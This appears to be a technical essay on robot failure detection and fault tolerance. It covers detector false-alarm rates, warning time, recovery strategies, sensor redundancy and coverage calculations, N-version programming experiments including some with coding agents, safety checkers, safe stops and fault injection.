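Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. The picking robot fails eight times in 400 picks. Suppose its detector catches 90% of failures and raises an alarm in 5% of successful picks:

| | Picks per shift | Alarms per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8 | 7.2 |
| Successes | 392 | 19.6 |
| Total | 400 | 26.8 |

Only about 27% of the alarms are real. If half of all picks failed, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Researchers often test detectors on tasks that the robot fails about half the time, so the results can understate the share of alarms that would be false on a robot that usually succeeds.

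The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.8%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be real. Conformal prediction needs at least 54 successful trials to guarantee that rate, which the picking robot could collect in little more than an hour. But raising the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms usually means missing more failures.

Requiring two detectors to agree can also reduce false alarms. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes an earlier method that raises an alarm only if the situation looks unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. If two detectors each had the rates above and erred independently, they would agree on about 6.5 real alarms and one false alarm per shift. In practice, the same odd-looking bag may well mislead both. Sentinel instead accepts an alarm from either detector, which catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

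Whether 27% is good enough depends on how long workers spend on alarms and how much time they save by preventing failures. If a worker spends 30 seconds on each alarm, 26.8 alarms take about 13 minutes per shift. Checking them is worthwhile if preventing a failure saves more than about two minutes, which is likely for a broken jar but less so for a carton that the arm can pick up again. Workers who find that nearly three in four alarms are false may also start to ignore them.

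A simple rule can be nearly as good as the detector. All eight failures involve transparent bags, so an alarm for every bag would catch every failure, and 8 of the 40 alarms (20%) would be real. The alarm would also come before the arm moved. Developers should therefore compare a detector with the best simple rule as well as with other detectors.

### Warning time

An alarm after the jar has dropped cannot save it. A useful alarm has to come early enough for the robot or a person to respond:

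time of failure − time of alarm > time needed to respond.

If a jar slips three seconds into a lift and the robot arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, an alarm at 2.6 seconds leaves 0.1 seconds to spare. An alarm at 2.8 seconds is too late, although most accuracy scores would count it as a success.

Published detection times often don't show whether an alarm would have been useful, because they are counted from the start of the trial rather than back from the failure. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, the average detection time was 47% of the maximum trial length. With a limit of 72 seconds, that would be 34 seconds, which is early enough if the item falls at 50 seconds but too late if it falls at 20. The paper's detector also scored 64% on a measure that penalises late alarms.

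Many detectors recognise failures as they happen. Agia states that Sentinel is not designed to predict failures. Xu and colleagues found that their detector's scores often jumped when an object slipped from the gripper. An alarm at that point can still stop the robot from closing an empty box, which is often a worse mistake than dropping the object.

The evidence on whether detectors can warn of a failure before it happens is mixed. In *SAFE*, people marked when each failed trial went wrong, and the detector sometimes raised an alarm before that point. *ActProbe* (2026), which looks for inconsistent or unusually large planned movements, reports that its alarms come before a failure is visible, and that *SAFE* raises none until the failure occurs. Each paper presents its own method, and the timing also depends on the alarm threshold, because lowering it gives earlier alarms but more false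 ones.

How much warning people need depends on the type of failure. The vision-language model in Sentinel took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is far too slow for a slipping jar but acceptable for a robot stalled in a corridor. With KnowNo, the robot asks its question before it moves, so the person can take as long as necessary.

Some failures give no warning. If a bag has a weak seam that no sensor can detect, the robot's observations before the seam tears are the same as in a successful pick. A detector can learn that one in five bags of that type will tear, but it cannot predict which ones will.

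## What does fault tolerance add when faults cannot all be foreseen?

A picking robot cannot predict that a bag will tear without warning, but it can notice that its suction cup is empty and fetch the items again. In *Tolerance of Design Faults*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues argue more generally that developers of critical systems should assume some faults remain after design and testing, and add fault tolerance to deal with them during operation.

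Some dangerous faults have causes that nobody listed, so a fault-tolerance mechanism is more useful if it detects effects rather than causes. Many causes can have the same effect. A wheeled robot may stand still because of a broken motor wire, a flat battery or a bug that stops the program from sending commands. A check that compares the robot's planned movement with the movement its sensors measure can detect all three. The robot can then stop or call for help before anyone knows the cause.

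Crestani and Godary-Dejean (2012), in *Fault Tolerance in Control Architectures for Mobile Robots*, argue that designers must forecast faults before they can detect them. Designers don't always need to foresee a fault's cause, but they largely do need to foresee its effect, since someone has to decide which states count as wrong. For example, a scale under the customer's box reveals a missing item whatever the reason for its absence, but not a cracked jar, which weighs the same as a whole one. A list of wrong effects is shorter than a list of causes, but nobody can show that it is complete either.

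### Detection, containment and recovery

Lussier and colleagues divide fault tolerance into detecting an error and recovering from it, often with a third task, containment, which keeps the error from spreading to other components. A common detector is the watchdog timer, which raises an alarm if a program does not report in time. Other detectors check that values are plausible or compare the outputs of two units that do the same job.

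Some checks interrupt the work to look for dormant faults. Every morning, the picking robot could hold its empty suction cup in open air and read the pressure sensor. If the sensor were stuck at the reading for a good seal, this test would reveal the fault before the first crumpled bag arrived.

How far a fault spreads depends on how engineers divide the system. If the navigation program and the brakes share one computer, a memory error in the program can disable the brakes. If the brakes have a separate controller, the same error may only make the robot lose its route.

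Recovery takes three forms:

- Rollback returns the system to a state that it saved before the error.
- Rollforward takes it to a new state from which it can continue, perhaps with reduced abilities.
- Compensation uses redundant information to get a correct result despite the error, for example by taking the majority of three readings.

Rollback works well for a database, but a robot can restore only its memory. If an arm has dropped and broken a jar, loading the state from two seconds earlier leaves the jar broken and makes the controller's memory wrong, because the saved state records a jar in the gripper. After most physical errors, the robot has to look at the scene again and roll forward from what it finds. Rollback also takes time, and Lussier and colleagues consider it poorly suited to tasks with strict deadlines. It is most useful before the robot moves, when software can discard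 a faulty plan without physical consequences.

According to Crestani and Godary-Dejean's survey, a robot can roll forward by retrying the action, using another method or sensor, repairing its plan, making a new plan, or asking a person. Retrying is quick and often works when the cause, such as a brief loss of signal, has passed. It doesn't help with a broken motor, and an arm that keeps pushing a jammed drawer may break the drawer. Making a new plan works in more situations, but the robot usually has to wait in a safe state while it plans.

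The speed of recovery can matter as much as the number of failures. The same survey gives Carlson's figures for two makes of field robot, both with a mean time between failures of about six hours. Inuktun's robots were available 90% of the time, because most of their faults were minor, while iRobot's were available only 36% of the time. The availability formula gives an average repair time of about 40 minutes for Inuktun's robots and nearly 11 hours for iRobot's.

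The cause of an error still matters after the robot recovers. If the picking robot fetches the missing item but keeps using the stuck sensor, the next crumpled bag will produce the same error. A person or a diagnostic program has to find the faulty part and take it out of use.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a robot needs a distance measurement and has two sensors that can provide it. If each sensor has a 0.01 probability of failing during a shift, and they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. This is also the probability that the robot loses the measurement, provided it always notices a failed sensor and switches to the other.

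Coverage is the probability that the mechanism detects and handles a fault, given that the fault occurs. If coverage is 95%, the robot also loses the measurement when one sensor fails and the robot goes on trusting it. The chance of that is

2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.00099,

which brings the total to about 0.0011. The undetected failures of a single sensor contribute ten times as much as double failures do.

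Dust, a faulty shared power cable or a bug in the driver software could disable both sensors at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If such causes account for 10% of each sensor's failures, they add 0.001 to the probability of losing both sensors in a shift, even with perfect coverage.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the measurement in a shift | About one shift in |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0100 | 100 |
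| Two sensors, perfect coverage, no common cause | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| Two sensors, 95% coverage | 0.0011 | 917 |
| Two sensors, perfect coverage, 10% common cause | 0.0011 | 925 |
| Two sensors, 95% coverage, 10% common cause | 0.0020 | 507 |
| Three sensors, 95% coverage | 0.0015 | 667 |

The last row is worse than the third because a third sensor adds another chance of an undetected failure. A third sensor does help if the robot detects failures by taking the majority of the three readings. If failures are independent, the probability that a majority of the sensors fail is about 0.0003, the same as for two sensors with 99% coverage. But adding copies cannot bring the risk below 0.001, the probability that a single cause disables all of them. Better detection and greater independence, such as a camera beside a laser scanner, therefore usually help more than another copy of the same sensor.

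When two sensors disagree, there is also no majority to show which one is wrong. Stopping whenever they disagree makes the robot safer than it would be with one sensor but less available, because it will stop in about 2% of shifts, twice as often as a single sensor fails.

### Do separately written programs fail independently?

Two computers that run the same program share all its bugs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, every program runs on each input, and the system uses the majority result. The method's benefit depends on whether the programs fail on different inputs.

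In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple missile-defence system without discussing the work with one another. Each program used simulated radar data and 15 geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor. After all 27 had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them on one million more inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

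The programs were good individually, with six never failing and the average program failing about 700 times in a million. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

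Algirdas Avižienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen in the 1970s, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the students who took part had followed no prescribed method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the programmers had done their own testing before the 200 test cases. The programs in their experiment also failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, where failure rates were available. A group led by a NASA researcher, which included one of the critics, had tested 20 programs from another project and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The critics had counted identical faults in the code, but programs with different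 faults can fail on the same input, and voting depends only on whether the outputs are wrong together.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence, because the critics offered no statistical test of it. Voting still helped in their experiment, and they never claimed it was useless. By the figures in their reply, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three, a reduction by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen by a factor of more than 600, to about one in a million. Powell and colleagues also note that a later analysis of the same data found a substantial improvement from voting.

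Coding agents have since made extra versions much cheaper to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

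Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who wrote the specification, thought that ambiguity had caused none of the common faults they examined. If Ron and colleagues are right, a clearer specification would have helped more than additional programmers.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability, the share of problems solved without any error, from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently. That percentage fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs in a group, so a developer who wants diversity would do better to use different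 models.

The same caution applies to learned policies, although none of these experiments tested any. Two networks trained on the same demonstrations share the same gaps in training, so both may reach for a bottle that is no longer there. For very rare failures, even a 100-year test could not justify assuming that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak for it to be taken as an axiom.

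Diverse programs are also expensive when people write them. Powell and colleagues cite estimates that they add 42% to 71% to development cost. Data diversity is a cheaper method in which the system runs the same program again on slightly altered input. This can help because many of the faults that survive testing appear only at rare input values. For example, the Husky rover's navigation program would not have crashed if its destination had been slightly further from the edge of the map. Data diversity works only if the task tolerates the altered input and the fault affects a small region of possible inputs.

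### A planner with a second model

Voting is no use for a program that plans a robot's actions, because two correct plans can look quite different. At LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, researchers instead kept a second planner in reserve. Each planner had its own model of the possible actions and their constraints. A small coordinating program, FTplan, switched between them:

1. FTplan asks one planner for a plan and starts a timer.
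2. If the timer runs out, FTplan asks the other planner.
3. If a plan arrives, the robot carries it out while FTplan watches for failed actions and unmet goals.
4. If an action fails, FTplan asks the other planner to plan again from the current situation.
5. If both planners fail in a row from the same situation, FTplan reports that the mission has failed, so that the robot can enter a safe state.

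FTplan may return to a planner that failed earlier, because an obstacle can make a good plan fail, and a faulty model may still work in a situation that does not activate its fault.

Powell and colleagues describe the test, in which a simulated planetary rover had to photograph rocks, communicate with an orbiter at set times and return to its starting point. The older model, which had already run on a real robot, used coordinates for positions, while the new one used named places. The researchers put 28 different faults into the older model and compared a rover that used only this model with one that had both. They ran each fault scenario 48 times, with three runs for each combination of four obstacle layouts and four missions. Each run took about 20 minutes, so each scenario took 16 hours.

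A mission counted as failed if the rover missed even one goal. The second model reduced failed missions by 41% in the three simpler layouts and by 29% across all four. In the hardest layout, even a planner without faults often found no solution, so a second planner helped less.

When the older model was faulty, the rover that had both models still did worse than a rover with a single fault-free model. FTplan detected a bad plan only after the robot had begun to carry it out, and by then a goal could be out of reach. If the rover drives the wrong way and misses its time slot with the orbiter, no later plan can recover that slot. A program that checked plans before execution might have prevented some of these losses, but the prototype did not include one.

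The test also favoured diversity, because the researchers put faults only into the older model, so no planted fault could affect both planners. The results show what a second model can do when the first is wrong, but not how often two teams would make the same mistake. *Fault tolerant planning* reports no significant effect on runtime performance, but developers still have to write the second model and keep both up to date.

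### Thirty faults on an office robot

In *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre (2015) began by listing how each software module of a two-wheeled Pioneer robot could fail, what might cause each failure and how severe the result would be. They listed 30 faults and used nine programs to detect them. Timing checks covered 17 of the faults, plausibility checks covered another nine, and only three required detailed models of the robot's normal behaviour.

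The robot's response depends on how severe the fault is. For a weak fault, it adjusts a setting. For a medium one, it switches to another way of doing the same task, and for a serious one, it asks a person or waits. A fatal fault ends the mission.

The published test is a single delivery run of about 75 metres, which took less than five minutes. The motors were real, but the researchers simulated the sonar readings so they could introduce faults when they wanted. The robot coped with several faults by itself. When its localisation program ran too slowly, the robot reduced the amount of computation, and when the wireless link dropped out for a few seconds, it waited for the link to return.

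An unexpected obstacle that blocked the route caused more trouble. As the robot tried to get round it, its two estimates of its own position drifted apart. The detector detected the disagreement without any information about the obstacle, as detection by effect is meant to do. The diagnosis then attributed the problem to the localisation program, and the robot continued on wheel measurements alone. It soon got lost, and an operator had to look through its camera, correct its position and give it a new route.

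Later, after a simulated permanent sonar failure, the robot drove on without obstacle avoidance until its bumper detected a collision. An operator then steered it the rest of the way. Crestani and colleagues count the run as a success because the robot delivered its object and the recovery mechanisms responded as intended. A hospital would probably prefer a robot that stops when it can no longer detect obstacles. One such run shows that the mechanisms work together, but it isn't enough to estimate how often they would save a mission.

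### A simple checker for a complex controller

A safety bag is a small program that intercepts commands and rejects those that break a set of safety rules. The LAAS robots have one between the program that carries out plans and the programs that run the hardware. It checks each request against the robot's current state and the developers' rules, such as the rule against driving fast with the arm extended.

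A checker can be much simpler than the controller it supervises, because it only has to recognise forbidden actions rather than find good ones. Developers can therefore prove the checker correct without proving the controller, as with the separate braking program described earlier.

When a robot rejects a command, it sometimes needs a replacement. A wheeled robot can brake if it receives no new command, but a walking robot in the middle of a step needs one immediately. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, supplies it from a second controller that is simple and well tested. The complex controller runs until the robot is about to leave the set of states from which the simple one can take over safely. A switch then hands control to the simple controller.

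The wheeled robot in the earlier braking proof illustrates how early the switch must act. At its maximum speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 1.05 metres to stop. If the switch checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.15 metres between checks. The switch must therefore start braking if the obstacle is less than 1.2 metres away. If it waited until the distance fell below 1.05 metres, the robot could already be too close to stop by the next check.

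A large safety margin slows the robot because the simple controller takes over often. A small margin depends on accurate measurements of speed, distance and grip. The checker can also share a weakness with the controller it supervises. If both use the same laser scanner, neither will detect a glass door. Giving the checker its own contact or ultrasonic sensor would remove that shared weakness.

Checkers can also have faults. In tests of the Dala rover's control software, the developers of one version had accidentally left out the protection for a whole family of rules. Such omissions are easier to find in a simple checker, but they can still occur.

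### Adapting to damage

Some robots can find a new way of moving after part of them breaks. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with a six-legged robot:

1. Before use, a program simulates the intact robot and builds a map of thousands of different gaits, with the expected speed of each.
2. When the damaged robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest expected speed.
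3. It measures the real speed and updates its expectations for similar gaits.
4. It repeats the process until it finds a gait nearly as fast as the best that it still expects.

The robot usually found a working gait within two minutes, even with a leg missing. It needed to know only how the damage affected its speed, not which leg had failed, so the method can handle damage that nobody listed in advance.

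A newer approach builds adaptation into the policy itself. For *LocoFormer* (2025), Liu, Pathak and Agarwal trained one network on many kinds of simulated robots with legs or wheels. The network uses a long history of its recent movements to adjust to the body it is controlling. It could control real robots it had not been trained on and cope with changes such as added weight and failed motors. In some cases, falls in early attempts helped it do better in later ones.

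Learning from falls is acceptable for a small robot in a laboratory. For a robot beside a patient or on a staircase, the first failed attempt may cause the accident that fault tolerance was meant to prevent. Adaptation is therefore most useful once the robot is somewhere it can experiment safely. Adaptation also changes the robot's behaviour, so a person who knew how it walked before the damage may no longer be able to predict its movements.

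### When stopping is not safe

Many fault-tolerant designs end by bringing the robot to a safe stop. This suits a slow wheeled robot, which stays upright without power and usually harms nobody by standing still, but other robots need working motors to remain safe.

A humanoid robot may stand with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above its ankles and one centimetre in front of them. If the ankle motors lose power and the rest of the body stays rigid, the centre of mass will be about 14 centimetres in front of the ankles one second later, and the robot will hit the floor less than a second after that. A drone that switches off its motors at a height of 20 metres reaches the ground in about two seconds, at roughly 70 kilometres per hour.

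A humanoid's safe state might be kneeling or sitting, and a drone's might be resting on clear ground. Reaching either takes time, power and at least some working sensors. Engineers therefore have to protect the robot's ability to reach its safe state as well as its normal task, for example with spare battery capacity or a balance controller that runs on a separate computer.

Aircraft designers face the same problem, because an airliner can't stop in the air. Powell and colleagues explain that each flight-control computer in the Airbus A320 runs two different programs and compares their results. If the results differ, the computer can disconnect its own outputs because another computer takes over. Four such computers, of two types from different manufacturers, can control the aircraft's pitch, and the pilots have a limited mechanical backup.

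Even for a wheeled robot, stopping is safe only in the right place. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. News videos showed cars standing at junctions with their hazard lights on while other traffic tried to get round them. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had passed through more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion. The company said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dark lights more decisively.

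The incident tested the cars' robustness more than their fault tolerance, because it could happen without any part of a car breaking. It still exposes a weakness in any fallback that relies on shared help. Suppose a fleet normally makes 200 requests an hour, and its staff can answer 1,200. If a power cut raises requests to 3,000 an hour, 1,800 are still waiting after the first hour. The fallback is adequate on an ordinary day but fails when one event makes many cars request help from the same staff at once.

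A car that stops at an empty kerb may do no harm, but the same manoeuvre in front of a fire station can block fire engines. Tests of a safe stop should therefore record where the robot stopped, how long it stayed there and what it blocked. They should also include events that make the whole fleet stop together.

### Measuring coverage by injecting faults

Developers cannot wait for enough natural faults to measure coverage, so they introduce faults deliberately. In fault injection, a tester disconnects a sensor, delays a message or changes a line of code, then records whether the robot detects the problem and handles it correctly. The estimated coverage is the number of faults handled divided by the number that became active. Counting dormant faults would distort the result, because the mechanism has nothing to detect until a fault becomes active.

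If the robot handles 950 of 1,000 active faults, its estimated coverage is 95%, with a 95% interval of 93.5% to 96.2%. The interval describes only the chance error in sampling from the kinds of fault the tester chose, and does not apply to other kinds.

Coverage, the share of faults a robot handles, also depends on the mix of faults. Suppose half of the faults injected in a test were dead sensors, of which the robot handled 99%, and half were frozen programs, of which it handled 91%. Average coverage in the test would be 95%. If nine in ten faults in real use were frozen programs and the rest were dead sensors, coverage would be about 92%. Testers should report coverage for each kind of fault, so that users can apply the proportions from their own records.

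Faults that are easy to plant may also be easier to handle than those that survive development. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing tend to catch the random mistakes of individual programmers, leaving misconceptions that several people share. A tool that plants faults by altering single lines of code imitates the random mistakes better than the shared misconceptions.

Testers can partly avoid having to foresee every fault by injecting effects instead of causes. For example, they can shift the robot's estimate of its position by half a metre and check whether it detects the error, without specifying whether a slipping wheel, a wrong map or a software bug caused it. The result applies to any cause that produces a similar shift, including causes nobody has thought of. A slow drift of a centimetre a minute needs a separate test, because it may never trigger the same check.

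The remaining uncertainty can matter more than the measured coverage. Suppose 12% of the faults in use are of kinds that nobody injected, and the robot handles half of those and 95% of the rest. Its real coverage is then about 90%. The pair of sensors expected to lose the measurement in one shift in 917 would instead lose it in about one in 463.
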